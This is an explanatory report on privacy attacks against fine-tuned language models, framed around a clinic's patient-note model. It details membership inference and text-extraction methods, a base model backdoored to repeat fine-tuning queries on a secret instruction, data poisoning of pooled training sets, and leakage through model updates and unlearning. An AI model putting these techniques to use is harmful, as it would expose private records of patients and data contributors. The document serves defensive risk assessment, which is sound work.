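The classifier also generalized better when its training examples were more varied. With 18,000 examples from one model and dataset, its AUC was 0.998 on new texts from that pair and 0.796 on other models and data. With the same number spread over 30 pairs, its AUC was 0.862 on new texts from those pairs and 0.860 on other models and data. An attacker therefore needs to train the classifier on examples from many fine-tuned models, but only has to do so once.

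### Models that fill in blanks

Diffusion language models generate text by filling in masked tokens, using the text on both sides of each gap, so an attacker can choose which tokens to hide. *JUMP* (Jun and No, 2026) uses the base model to select the 64 tokens of a candidate that are hardest for it to predict. It masks all 64 together and compares how well the target model and the base model restore them. It caps each token's difference in log-probability at 0.405, a 1.5-fold change in probability, so that a few extreme tokens can't dominate the average.

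Two diffusion language models, LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B, were fine-tuned on 1,000 documents from each of six sources, with 1,000 held-out documents for comparison. The new test had a mean AUC of 0.902 for LLaDA and 0.942 for Dream. An earlier attack that masks random tokens had 0.819 for LLaDA and 0.851 for Dream, and needed 32 runs per document instead of three. At a 1% false positive rate, the new test detected 47% of members for LLaDA, compared with 26% for the earlier attack. A version of the new test that uses only the fine-tuned model had a mean AUC of 0.609 for LLaDA and 0.638 for Dream, so the comparison with the base model is as important for diffusion models as for the others.

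### Where the tests fail

The comparison works worst on WikiText, where the learned classifier detected only 13.0% of members for Llama-2, compared with 80.9% on XSum. Ilić and colleagues say this is probably because Llama-2 saw these Wikipedia articles during pretraining. If the base model already gives a text a high probability, fine-tuning can't raise it much further.

This is probably only part of the explanation. Mistral 7B was very likely pretrained on Wikipedia too, yet the classifier detected 66.6% of its WikiText members. Two sizes of Pythia pretrained on the same corpus also gave different AUCs, 0.944 for the smaller and 0.796 for the larger. This failure would give a clinic little protection, because its notes were never public. It would help hide only standard consent wording and passages copied from published guidelines.

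The error-position score was also unreliable on WikiText. At a 1% false positive rate, it detected 66.3% of GPT-2's members in the January experiment but only 5.8% when largely the same team re-ran it in April, although AUC barely changed (0.984 and 0.971). A few non-members with very high scores can cause this, because they raise the detection threshold but hardly affect AUC. The April experiment used half the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and reserved only about 500 texts from each group for testing. If the threshold was set on those 500 non-members, about five of them determined it. The learned classifier still detected 63.2% of the same model's members, so the signal had not disappeared.

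Length is another source of error. On news articles of natural length, Ilić and colleagues found that the non-members the error-position score wrongly flagged were mostly short. Short texts have fewer wrong positions to add up, so chance alone can produce an extreme value of P / N. The members it missed were long, averaging 430 tokens against 354 for all members, and fine-tuning had on average made their tokens slightly less probable. Window voting works better on longer texts. Its AUC fell from 0.833 to 0.606 when Chen and colleagues cut texts from 512 tokens to 64. Clinical notes range from two-line phone messages to long discharge summaries, so an attacker would do better with a separate threshold for each range of lengths.

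Detection is also less accurate when training has a weaker effect on the model. For a small Qwen model fine-tuned on WikiText, the error-position score's AUC fell from 0.870 with 10,000 training texts to 0.724 with 250,000. On LLaDA, Jun and No's test was close to chance after one pass over the data, with an AUC of 0.526, and reached 0.732 after two. After one pass on GPT-2 XL, however, the error-position score detected 54.1% of members at a 1% false positive rate. GPT-2 XL's learning rate was more than ten times the highest used for LLaDA. The number of passes alone is therefore a poor predictor of how exposed a model is.

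### What a positive result means

The rarer training records are among the candidates, the less likely it is that a flagged record was used in training. Suppose one in every 1,000 candidate notes was in the clinic's training data. A test with a 46.7% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate would flag, on average, 0.467 training notes and 9.99 other notes per 1,000 candidates, so about 4.5% of the flagged notes would be training notes. With a 33.1% detection rate and a 0.1% false positive rate, it would flag 0.331 training notes and 0.999 others, raising that share to about 25%.

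The general rule is Bayes's theorem in terms of odds:

odds after a positive result = odds before × (detection rate / false positive rate)

A positive result multiplies the odds by 46.7 in the first case and by 331 in the second.

| Chance of membership before the test | After a positive result (46.7% detection, 1% false positives) | After a positive result (33.1% detection, 0.1% false positives) |
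|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.5% | 25% |
| 1 in 100 | 32% | 77% |
| 1 in 10 | 84% | 97% |
| 1 in 2 | 98% | 99.7% |

The two result columns come from different experiments, Llama-2 on AG News and GPT-2 on XSum, so they don't show what one attacker would gain from a stricter threshold. For Llama-2 on AG News, tightening the threshold to a 0.1% false positive rate would raise the share of members among flagged notes from 4.5% to about 13%.

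An attacker with a long list of candidates can therefore use these tests to shorten it, but not to make a reliable claim about any one patient on it. From a million candidates that include 1,000 members, the first test would select 10,457, of which 467 would be members. The shorter list helps someone who can check the selected notes another way, or who loses little by being wrong, such as a fraudster sending targeted messages.

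Testing several notes about the same patient can give stronger evidence than testing one. If the patient's notes were either all in the training data or all outside it, and the test's mistakes on them were independent, two positive results would multiply the odds by 46.7 twice, raising a chance of 1 in 1,000 to 69%. The true figure would be lower, because the test is likely to make the same mistakes on notes by the same doctor about the same illness.

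A positive result is much more reliable when the attacker already suspects a particular person. If an employer has an employee's note and thinks there is a 50% chance that the addiction service's model was trained on it, a positive result raises that estimate to 98%. A negative result changes the estimate much less. The first test misses 53.3% of training records, so a negative result lowers the estimate only to 35%. The second test misses two-thirds of them, so the estimate falls only to 40%.

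All these figures assume that the employer can set the threshold correctly, using similar notes known not to be in the training data. To be 95% confident that the false positive rate is at most 0.1%, the employer would need to test about 3,000 such notes without a false alarm, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If the employer used notes from another hospital, many more of the clinic's notes that were not in the training data could exceed the threshold because of the clinic's house style. If the false positive rate were actually 10%, a positive result would raise a 50% chance of membership to 82% instead of 98%.

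The strictest published figures have a similar weakness. With 1,000 non-members, a false positive rate of 0.1% means one false alarm. For LLaDA fine-tuned on general web text, Jun and No estimated a detection rate of 10% at this false positive rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 53%. The January experiments are more reliable because they used 10,000 non-members each.

### How closely the tests resemble a real clinic

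Using balanced sets of members and non-members does not affect the error rates, because each rate is a share of one group only. The balance is misleading only if a reader takes a good detection rate to mean that most flagged texts are members.

The clinic has 2,000 notes, whereas most of these experiments used 10,000 texts, and smaller training sets have generally meant more exposure. It makes the same three passes over its data. Many of its notes will be longer than 128 tokens, which should help window voting in particular. In the January experiments, the team joined consecutive articles and cut the result into equal pieces, so a "text" was not necessarily a whole record.

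Other differences favour the clinic. Notes that staff copy forward and edit are harder to tell apart than separate news articles. A note outside the training set that nearly repeats one inside it will often look like a member. Training settings can also change the results considerably. In the April experiments, the error-position score detected 25.2% of Llama-2's AG News members instead of 46.7%, even though the team had updated all the weights. At that rate, if one candidate note in 1,000 were a member, only 2.5% of flagged notes would be members.

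All the tests also assume that the attacker has the exact text and can read the probability the model assigns to each token. The learned classifier also needs the model's scores for its entire vocabulary. An employer with copies of the note and the clinic's fine-tuned model would have everything required, but someone who can use only the letter-drafting tool could not run any of the tests as published.

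## From identifying records to recovering their text

Attackers can recover text they do not have by making the target model generate candidates and then using the base model to decide which candidate is real. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* used a similar two-stage scheme on GPT-2 in 2020. Wang and colleagues adapted it to fine-tuned models, where attackers can use the public base model to rank the candidates.

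### Generating candidates and ranking them

The attacker gives the target the opening of a record, samples several continuations and keeps the one with the lowest loss ratio.

This can fail in two ways. The target may never produce the true continuation, or the ranking may prefer a false one. If the target gives the true continuation a probability of p, the chance that it appears at least once in n samples is

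1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 20 samples, the chance is 88% if p is 0.1, 64% if p is 0.05, 18% if p is 0.01 and 2% if p is 0.001.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 1,000 texts from a held-out part of the Pile, the public corpus used to train Pythia. For 500 texts, they gave each model the first 50 tokens, sampled 20 continuations and checked whether the top-ranked one matched the next 50 tokens exactly. The table shows how often it matched.

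| Model | 1 pass | 2 passes | 3 passes | 4 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0% | 1.6% | 53.6% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0% | 1.6% | 47.2% | 87.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.8% | 7.8% | 59.2% | 89.8% |
| Llama 7B | 0.6% | 9.8% | 60.2% | 90.2% |
| Llama 7B chat | 0.4% | 14.4% | 62.2% | 89.2% |

The paper's main claim is that an attacker can extract over half of the texts in a fine-tuning dataset, where extracting a text means reproducing 50 of its tokens when given the 50 before them. This held for four of the five models after three passes, and for all five after four. The texts averaged 441 tokens, so reproducing 50 tokens from 60% of them recovers only about 7% of the dataset's tokens.

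The clinic also makes three passes, which in this experiment is just after the steep rise. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) studied how often sensitive information must recur in fine-tuning data before an attacker can extract it. It also found a sharp rise with repetition, but where the rise came varied substantially between models, and even between training runs, so the clinic can't assume that two passes would be safe.

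Inexact outputs can also reveal private text. After two passes, the chat model's top-ranked continuation was exactly right for only 14.4% of texts, but on average 48% of its tokens matched the true ones. For a patient's note, such an output would mix real details with invented ones, and the attacker could not tell which were real.

Ranking generated text differs from membership inference because the model already assigns every candidate a high probability. Wang and colleagues saw this with pretraining data, which has no base model to compare with. Two classifiers that separated members from non-members picked the true continuation from among 20 generated ones 15.2% and 22.1% of the time. Retraining them on generated text raised these rates to 90.1% and 88.3%.

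For fine-tuned models, the loss ratio needed no such retraining, and most failures came from generation. For Pythia 2.8B after three passes, 34.6% of the true continuations had a probability of at most 0.001, so 20 samples were very unlikely to include them. The attack recovered 59.2%, which leaves only about 6% of texts lost to wrong rankings or unlucky sampling.

### When the attacker knows only a few tokens

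Fifty tokens is a lot of a private note for an attacker to know. For attackers who know only the first two, four or eight tokens, Wang and colleagues measured how likely the model was to generate the true continuation. They did not run the ranking with these shorter prefixes and count recoveries.

After three passes, the next 50 tokens had a probability above 0.1 for the following shares of texts:

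- with two known tokens, 35% to 49%, depending on the model
- with eight known tokens, 51% to 69%
- with 50 known tokens, 51% to 69%

Eight tokens were therefore about as useful as 50. The number of passes mattered far more. With two known tokens, the share rose from zero after one pass to between 0.6% and 13.6% after two. Ranking should also be easier with a short opening, because the false candidates differ more from the true text.

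However, two tokens help an attacker only if they single out a record. The probabilities of all possible continuations add up to 1, so fewer than ten notes with the same opening can each have a continuation with a probability above 0.1. If all 2,000 of the clinic's notes began "Dear Dr", those words would be nearly useless. A rare surname would be much more useful, although several notes about the same patient would still split the probability between them.

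### Where generation leaves the training text

Recovering a complete answer in one attempt is much harder than recovering 50 tokens in 20 attempts. In *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on a public set of instructions paired with responses, the usual format for teaching a model a task. They queried the model 10,000 times, and none of its answers exactly matched the training response.

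The model had still learned a good deal about those responses. When the team supplied the correct response up to a given point, the model's first choice for the next token was right 83% of the time. But if errors were independent, a model with that accuracy would get 50 tokens in a row right only about once in 11,000 attempts. Even one early error can prevent the model from reproducing the response. If the training response starts with a line of code and the model starts with "Here's", the rest of its output will fit the wrong opening.

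Differences in training also help explain why these results differ so much from Wang and colleagues'. Li, Wu and colleagues kept the version of the model that did best on held-out data, so they stopped before heavy memorisation set in, and their learning rate was a tenth of Wang and colleagues'.

Their attack tries to correct the early errors. Using only the target, it finds the points where the target's next-token prediction was uncertain. It then makes the target continue from its second most likely token at those points, which produces a set of alternative responses. The base generates its own responses for comparison. The attacker keeps the target's response that is most like the base's, which is meant to catch examples the target learned poorly, and the one least like the target's other attempts, which is meant to catch examples it learned well.

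The attacker must see the probabilities of the generated tokens and know all or part of either the instruction or the response. Li, Wu and colleagues tested the attack on models fine-tuned on 3,000 coding or mathematics examples. They measured success mainly with BLEU, which scores from 0 to 1 how much two texts overlap in short word sequences. The earlier method in the table also compares a model before and after further training, but takes 6.4 times as much computation.

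| What the attacker knows | Data | Direct queries | Earlier method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole instruction | Code | 0.651 | 0.645 | 0.676 |
| Whole instruction | Maths | 0.390 | 0.413 | 0.445 |
| A quarter of the instruction's sentences | Maths | 0.205 | 0.221 | 0.255 |
| Whole response, seeking the instruction | Maths | 0.181 | 0.198 | 0.227 |

Across all settings, the new method scored 9.96% higher than direct queries and 5.73% higher than the earlier method. These gains are relative and amount to only a few hundredths of a BLEU point. The gain was larger on a model fine-tuned on real conversations between users and ChatGPT, where BLEU rose from 0.210 to 0.313. High scores also overstate the leak, because any competent solution to a coding task will share wording with the training response.

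Li, Wu and colleagues also tested a defence in which the provider inflates the reported probability of the top token to hide from attackers where the model was unsure. The model's first-choice output stays the same, and with most sampling settings the defence changed accuracy on a coding benchmark by less than 3 percentage points. But the provider must know what level of uncertainty the attacker is looking for. An attacker could also estimate the true probabilities by repeating each query many times, although this would be much more expensive.

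### Steering generation away from the base

An attacker can also use the base while the target is still writing. Before choosing each token, the attacker adjusts the target's raw scores:

steered score = target's score + β × (target's score − base's score)

β sets how strongly the formula exaggerates what fine-tuning changed. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) uses this formula to recover fine-tuning text word for word. It traces the formula to a 2021 method for making models less toxic and notes that several research communities have since rediscovered it.

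Suppose that after "broke a wrist on the", the clinic's model gives "stairs" a probability of 0.5 and "ferry" 0.3, while the base model gives them 0.5 and 0.01. With β at 1, each token's new weight is its target probability times the ratio of target to base. That gives 0.5 for "stairs" and 9 for "ferry", so the steered model is 18 times as likely to write "ferry" as "stairs". This calculation can also promote nonsense, because a token that is very unlikely under both models may still have a high ratio. The method therefore considers only tokens that are already reasonably likely.

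Pi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing supervised fine tuning samples*, combine this steering with ranking candidates by the loss ratio. They argue that unsteered models drift back towards the general style of their pretraining, and that earlier methods choose among candidates by similarity of meaning, which can't distinguish a memorised response from a good paraphrase. They report better extraction than earlier methods on datasets from several fields.

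The formula also works for image generators. Wu, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models*, derive it from an assumption about what fine-tuning does. If q is the distribution of the fine-tuning data, they treat the tuned model as a blend of q and the base:

p_tuned ∝ p_base^(1−λ) × q^λ

The number λ grows from 0 towards 1 as training continues. Taking logarithms and solving for q gives, up to a constant,

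log q = log p_tuned + (1/λ − 1) × (log p_tuned − log p_base)

This is the steering formula with β equal to 1/λ − 1. If fine-tuning has gone halfway (λ = 0.5), β is 1. If it has gone nine-tenths of the way (λ = 0.9), the tuned model already resembles its training data, so β is about 0.11 and the base model contributes little.

With this method, Wu and colleagues extracted about 20% of the fine-tuning images in most cases. The training sets were tiny, such as ten paintings by one artist. The attacker needs the weights of both models and, by default, the caption used in training.

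### Base models prepared for extraction

In all these attacks, the base model has not been tampered with and the leak comes from ordinary training. A dishonest supplier can do more harm by tampering with a base model before releasing it. In *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained base models to respond to a secret instruction by repeating user queries from their training data. After someone else fine-tuned the model, it still responded to the instruction, but now repeated the new owner's queries. The supplier only needs to send text to the fine-tuned model and read its replies, without comparing two sets of probabilities.

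For the clinic, the queries might be the patient notes doctors paste in, and the responses might be the letters the model learns to write. The experiments used 5,000 public examples at a time, either general instructions or a mixture that included financial questions. In the settings the researchers consider practical, the supplier has to guess the first words of queries from public datasets. The best attack in these settings tried up to 300 first words, drew 2,000 outputs for each plausible one, and recovered 76.3% of the queries word for word. When the supplier knew every real first word and how many queries began with it, the figure reached 94.9%.

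With fewer outputs, the attack recovered 39.6% of queries from a prepared 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 9.1% from an unprepared one given the same instruction.

The attack works only if fine-tuning computes loss on the queries as well as the responses, which several common training tools do by default. When the researchers excluded the queries from the loss, the average overlap between an output and the closest training query fell from 29.8% to 5.2%, which they consider low enough to make extraction infeasible. The clinic could do the same to protect the pasted notes, but not the letters, because the model has to learn from them. This defense also doesn't apply if the clinic trains on whole notes with no separate query.

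Other defences did worse:

- **More fine-tuning.** This strengthened the attack. Average overlap rose from 10.5% after one pass to 62.9% after ten.
- **Probing for the hidden habit.** Asking a model to repeat its training queries exposed the preparation when the secret instruction was an ordinary sentence. It gave almost no sign when the secret instruction was a meaningless string.
- **LoRA, compression to 8 bits and safety training.** None of these stopped the attack.
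- **Differential privacy.** This cut average overlap from 50.9% to about 1%, but accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 14.0% to between 1.2% and 4.6%.

The simplest precaution is to get the base model from a supplier the clinic has reason to trust, although a well-regarded supplier could still be dishonest.

### Poisoned contributions to pooled data

A trustworthy base model does not help if the people contributing training data may be dishonest. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) studies an attacker who contributes a few examples to a shared dataset. Some are ordinary questions and answers. In others, the prompt asks for a question on a given topic and the response is such a question. The model learns to answer such requests with training questions, including those that other people contributed. The attacker does not know which base model the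 developer uses and sees only the text that the finished model produces.

With 50 poisoned examples among about 5,000, the share of other people's questions that the attack recovered almost word for word rose from 2.38% to 8.84% for one Qwen model and from 1.90% to 5.85% for one Llama model. These were among the largest relative increases. Recovery from Llama rose little on a different mathematics dataset, and on short financial questions, 100 poisoned examples slightly reduced recovery from both Qwen models. More queries increased recovery. With ten times the usual number, the attack recovered 19.31% of the questions from a smaller Qwen model whose training data contained 100 poisoned examples.

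Filtering the contributions mostly failed because the poisoned examples look like normal teaching material. The best filter caught 38.8% of them, and 63% of the examples it flagged were not poisoned. Computing loss only on responses worked better. For the smaller Qwen model on mathematics, it reduced recovery under poisoning from 6.48% to 1.70%, slightly below the 1.84% for an unpoisoned model trained in the usual way. Even with this defense, poisoning still raised recovery slightly in three of the four settings tested.

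Furukawa and Oprea also re-ran the attack with a prepared base model and recovered between 0.2% and 5.7% of questions almost word for word, far below the original study's results. The number of queries explains some of the gap but probably not all of it, because Zhang and colleagues reached about 40% on general instructions with only 15,000 outputs. The number of training passes may explain more. The re-run used three passes and the original used five, and in the original study average overlap rose from 18.1% after the third pass to 44.2% after the fifth. The 76.3% figure therefore shows what a prepared model can leak under favourable conditions, and other developers may lose much less.

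### How much the base model adds

The attacks in these experiments succeeded mostly because of what the attacker knew or controlled beforehand. Furukawa and Oprea tested unpoisoned models with an attacker who knew only the subject of the training data. From about 40,000 outputs per model, the attack recovered between 1.2% and 2.4% of the training questions, compared with at most about 0.5% before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues' attacker, who knew 50 tokens of each text, recovered between 47% and 62% after the same number of passes. The models, data and matching rules differ, but those differences probably don't explain such a wide gap.

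When a model has memorised a text well, the base model probably adds little to the attack. After three passes on Llama 7B, 69.6% of the true continuations had a probability above 0.05, and nearly all of these were above 0.1. A continuation above 0.1 should appear at least twice in 20 samples on average, while a false continuation of 50 tokens is less likely to recur word for word. An attacker who kept the most frequent output might therefore have recovered many of the same texts. Wang and colleagues give recovery rates only for the loss ratio, so exactly how much the base model contributed is unknown.

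The results of Li, Wu and colleagues also suggest that the base model contributes only modestly. When they replaced the true base with Gemma 7B, an unrelated public model, BLEU barely changed, from 0.465 to 0.463, while direct queries scored 0.387. Their attack therefore gained almost nothing from having the right base. Of the two responses compared, the one chosen for its similarity to the base's was better in 54% of cases when the attacker sought responses, but in only 31% when the attacker sought instructions. In the other cases, the attacker could have chosen the better response without any base.

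The base model could matter more when the attacker starts with no text. Furukawa and Oprea count a question as recovered if any output matches it, and do not require the attacker to identify which outputs are genuine. At the upper end of their unpoisoned results, about 120 real questions would be among 40,000 outputs. If each appeared once, a test with a 46.7% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate would flag 56 real questions and 399 other outputs. Of the flagged outputs, 12% would be genuine, compared with 0.3% of all outputs. However, those error rates come from human-written text, and generated text may be harder to classify.

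## Withholding the base model, hiding which one was used, and releasing updates

An attacker who lacks the exact base model can use another model as the reference, or use none. A substitute may be nearly as good for recovering text, since Li, Wu and colleagues' extraction attack worked almost equally well with an unrelated model. The right reference matters more when the attacker is trying to tell whether a particular note was in the training data.

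### Using a related model as the reference

Replacing the base with a related model adds an error to the log ratio:

log p_target(x) − log p_related(x) = [log p_target(x) − log p_base(x)] + [log p_base(x) − log p_related(x)]

The first bracket is the ratio the attacker wants. The second compares two models that never saw the clinic's notes, so it adds noise and no information about membership. In the earlier example, the log ratios were 2 for the stock line about follow-up and 20 for the ferry sentence. Suppose a related model gives these sentences average log-probabilities of −1.5 and −1.6, where the true base gave −1.1 and −2.0. The log ratios become 10 and 12, and the attacker can barely tell the two sentences apart.

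Chen and colleagues measured this loss on the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model they had fine-tuned on synthetic educational texts. They varied only the reference. The percentages are the shares of training texts detected at a 1% false positive rate.

| Reference | Window voting, AUC | Window voting, detected | Loss ratio, AUC | Loss ratio, detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True base (Pythia 2.8B) | 0.837 | 14.6% | 0.703 | 3.7% |
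| Pythia 1.4B | 0.774 | 7.7% | 0.692 | 3.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.769 | 7.1% | 0.695 | 3.7% |
| Pythia 160M | 0.692 | 6.2% | 0.656 | 2.9% |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.673 | 4.4% | 0.685 | 3.8% |
| None | 0.569 | 1.8% | 0.568 | 1.7% |

When the reference was a sibling model half the target's size, window voting detected about half as many training texts as it did with the true base. It still beat the plain loss ratio with the true base, so the better attack more than made up for the worse reference. The loss ratio's results hardly depended on the reference, unless the reference was tiny. This may be because jargon words already make the ratio noisy, so a little more noise from a mismatched reference has little effect. Window voting counts small differences in short runs of tokens, which a mismatched reference can easily reverse. GPT-J did worst as a reference, and Chen and colleagues suspect this is partly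 because it divides text into tokens differently from Pythia.

If the employer starts with a 50% suspicion, a positive result from window voting would raise it to 94% with the true base, 89% with the half-size sibling and 64% with no reference. Hiding the base would therefore help the clinic considerably if attackers had no substitute, but much less if they could get a closely related model. Even GPT-J was trained on the same public corpus as Pythia, so a model with different pretraining data might be a worse reference than any in the table.

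### Using a model trained on similar records

An attacker can also train a shadow model on similar records so that it learns the field's style. The evidence conflicts on whether this works better than using the true base model. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) ranks a shadow model first, the true base second, and models of the same family and similar size third. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that the true base works better than a shadow model.

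Marek and colleagues trained their shadow models on another part of the dataset used for the target model, which in the clinic's case would require a second set of the clinic's own notes. Ran and colleagues attacked models fine-tuned on one collection of news articles and trained their shadow models on another, so their attacker is more like an outsider with notes from a different hospital. For such an attacker, the public base is probably the best reference available, and it requires no training.

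An insider with some of the clinic's notes could do much better by using a shadow model. When Marek and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on chat conversations, their attack with a shadow model had an AUC of 0.86, while a comparison with the true base had 0.51, which is close to guessing. With full fine-tuning on the same conversations, the AUC was 1.00 with the shadow model and 0.94 with the base. These gaps overstate the value of the shadow model, because the team also used a stronger attack with it than with the base.

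The lower part of their ranking has weaker support. The main test comparing different public models as references used targets trained with differential privacy, and attacks on those targets were already close to guessing. On text unlike the pretraining data, the choice among those public models made little difference.

Banaei and colleagues compared several levels of access with the same statistic. On OLMo 2, the AUC was 0.519 with no reference, 0.603 with the published checkpoint (the equivalent of the clinic's public base), 0.745 with a model retrained on the same data in another order, and 0.767 with the ideal reference. When they set a separate threshold for each kind of document, the attack detected 2.8% of members with the published checkpoint, 8.2% with the retrained model and 16.5% with the ideal reference, at a 1% false positive rate. In that experiment, the base raised the AUC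 by only about a third as much as the ideal reference did. Most of the remaining gain came from using a model that had seen similar data, and a developer supplies such a model when it releases an earlier version of its own.

### When the attacker needs no reference

Withholding the base model protects least when fine-tuning has left a strong trace. In the April 2026 experiments by Ilić and colleagues, using the target's loss alone detected 35.6% of members on Mamba at a 1% false positive rate, and subtracting the base's loss gave 34.6%. Subtracting it also lowered detection on RecurrentGemma, from 18.5% to 9.4%, but raised it on RWKV, from 10.8% to 30.8%. On the seven transformers, which had weaker traces, it raised detection from 3.6% to 5.6%.

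Overtraining has a similar effect. Ran and colleagues fine-tuned three models with LoRA for up to ten passes. After three passes on medical exam questions, the best attack on Llama 2 had an AUC of 0.689 without the base model and 0.775 with it. By the tenth pass, the best AUCs approached 1.0, and on conversations between users and chatbots, attacks without the base had come to outperform those with it. Stibbe and colleagues' overtrained model was fully exposed without any public base, so a clinic that relies on a hidden base must also avoid overtraining.

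### Concealing which base the developer used

A developer who starts from a public model could keep its name secret. This is hardest for someone who releases only a LoRA adapter, the file of added matrices, because every user needs to know which base model to load with it. Ran and colleagues point out that the name usually appears in the adapter's metadata or in its model card, the description published with a model.

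The developer could instead add the adapter's changes to the base's weights and release the combined model under a new name. This does little to hide which base was used. LoRA usually changes only some of a model's matrices, so anyone can compare the release with the public file and find that the other matrices are identical. Full fine-tuning changes every matrix, but only slightly. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Sally Zhu and colleagues tested whether two sets of weights came from separate random starting points, and correctly identified every related pair among 21 open models.

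Keeping the weights private removes that route, but the model's answers can still reveal its parent. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) relies on ordinary customisation leaving a model measurably more similar to its parent than to unrelated models, and reports high accuracy on real-world benchmarks. The test is meant to detect licence breaches and problematic customised models, but an attacker could use it to choose a reference model.

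Suppose an attacker gives the clinic's model 1,000 ordinary prompts with no medical content. The model's next word matches one public model's 620 times and any unrelated model's at most 480 times. If the prompts are independent, the gap of 14 percentage points is more than six times its standard error of about 2.2 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Several models in the same family might match about equally well. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that if the attacker chose the wrong one, the attack would be somewhat less accurate but would still work.

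An attacker who can read probabilities can also try each popular public model and keep the one whose probabilities are closest to the fine-tuned model's. There are few plausible bases, and the way the fine-tuned model divides text into tokens rules out many of them. Hiding the base can also conflict with its licence. For example, the Llama 3 licence requires anyone who distributes a model derived from Llama 3 to put "Llama 3" at the start of its name.

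Hiding the base model may still stop someone who would not bother to run these tests. It should not count as lasting protection, because once somebody identifies the base of a released model, the developer can't change it.

### Chat-only releases and withdrawn weights

Suppliers often train a base model further so that it follows instructions, and some release only this chat-tuned version. If that public version is the only one the clinic can obtain, the clinic has to use it as its base, and the attacker can download the same model to use as a reference.

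Withholding the earlier checkpoint matters only if the developer has private access to it. For example, a supplier might fine-tune its unreleased base model on a hospital's records, then give the result the same chat training as its public model. The attacker would then have to compare two chat-tuned models, only one of which was trained on the hospital's records.

The OLMo experiment included a close equivalent. Banaei and colleagues put both of their models, one with the inserted documents and one without, through the full official chat training with the same data, order and random seeds. The average membership effect kept 89% of its size, but AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697 because the scores of individual documents became noisier. At a 1% false positive rate, detection was 3.8% before chat training and 4.7% after. Chat training did not remove the evidence, and the public chat-tuned model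 would remain a usable reference. A real supplier's two chat-training runs would differ more than these did, which would presumably weaken the attack.

An outsider may also be able to approximate the missing base model. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b in August 2025 without its base model. Within days, the researcher Jack Morris trained a small LoRA update for it on about 20,000 ordinary web documents. The updated model continued text freely, as a base model does, and reproduced passages from some published books. Chat training had left much of the model's earlier behaviour intact, and a modest amount of work could bring it back. The update did not recover the original weights, and without them outsiders cannot check how closely the probabilities match. Since a small mismatch is enough to weaken a membership test, the experiment is weaker evidence about recovering an exact reference than about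 recovering memorised text.

Withdrawing a base model after its release does even less, because existing copies remain. Many people need to keep their copies because their adapters won't run without the base, and the clinic would too. A withdrawal could inconvenience attackers who arrive later, but they need only one copy, and popular models have many, including converted versions.

### How one release exposes another

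A developer who releases updates to a model gives the attacker new references. Suppose the clinic releases a model in January trained on 2,000 notes, and another in July trained on the same notes and 200 new ones. For the new notes, the January model is a much better reference than the public base because it has already learned the clinic's style, drug names and templates. Most of the gain from this general learning should cancel when the attacker compares the July model with the January one, making the effect of the new notes easier to see.

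Santiago Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues described this risk in 2020, in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*. Their differential score adds up the change in probability at each token:

score(x) = Σᵢ [p_new(xᵢ | earlier tokens) − p_old(xᵢ | earlier tokens)]

The formula uses probabilities instead of their logarithms, so very unlikely tokens can't dominate the score. A rise from 0.1 to 0.6 adds 0.5, while a rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 adds only 0.0099, although the second is the larger change in log-probability. An attacker can use the score to test a known phrase, or search for the highest-scoring phrases without knowing any of the new text. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found that comparing two versions of a model this way could reveal detailed information about the data that changed between them.

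In July, the clinic could retrain from the public base with all the notes in a new order, instead of continuing from the January model. This would add randomness, but perhaps not much. In the OLMo experiment, random differences between runs accounted for only about 12% of the variation in the membership effect between pairs of documents. Fine-tuning on a few thousand notes might vary more from run to run, so the clinic would need to measure that variation itself.

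Removing the January model from the drafting tool in July does not stop an attacker who has already recorded the probabilities it gave to a set of texts, because the attacker can still compare them with the July model's. This works only for texts the attacker tested in January, whereas a saved copy of the January weights allows new tests at any time.

### When a patient asks for deletion

An update can also expose records that the developer removes. Suppose a patient asks the clinic to delete their notes. The most thorough response is exact unlearning, in which the clinic discards the old model and retrains from the public base without those notes. The new model contains nothing learned from the notes, but anyone who kept the old model can now compare the two. Because they differ mainly in whether they were trained on the deleted notes, the new model is close to the ideal reference for an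 attack on those notes.

*Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) used such a pair to extract the deleted text. It applied the steering formula from the previous section, with the old model as the target and the new one in place of the base, to move generation towards information that only the old model contains.

The team fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, and Llama 2 7B on three public datasets for testing unlearning. They then retrained each model without a tenth of the data. The attacker knew the first half of each deleted text and tried to produce the rest. The table shows how often the output matched the rest exactly or contained all of it in order.

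| Dataset and model | New model alone | Old model alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| MUSE, Llama 2 | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU, Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| TOFU, Llama 2 | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| WMDP, Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| WMDP, Llama 2 | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

Deletion worked against someone who has only the new model, but for someone with both models, retraining increased the leak in every case and more than doubled it in two. Wu, Pang and colleagues conclude that unlearning can make private information easier to extract, but this is true only for people who kept the old model or its saved probabilities. With Llama 2, the old model alone already revealed most of what they recovered.

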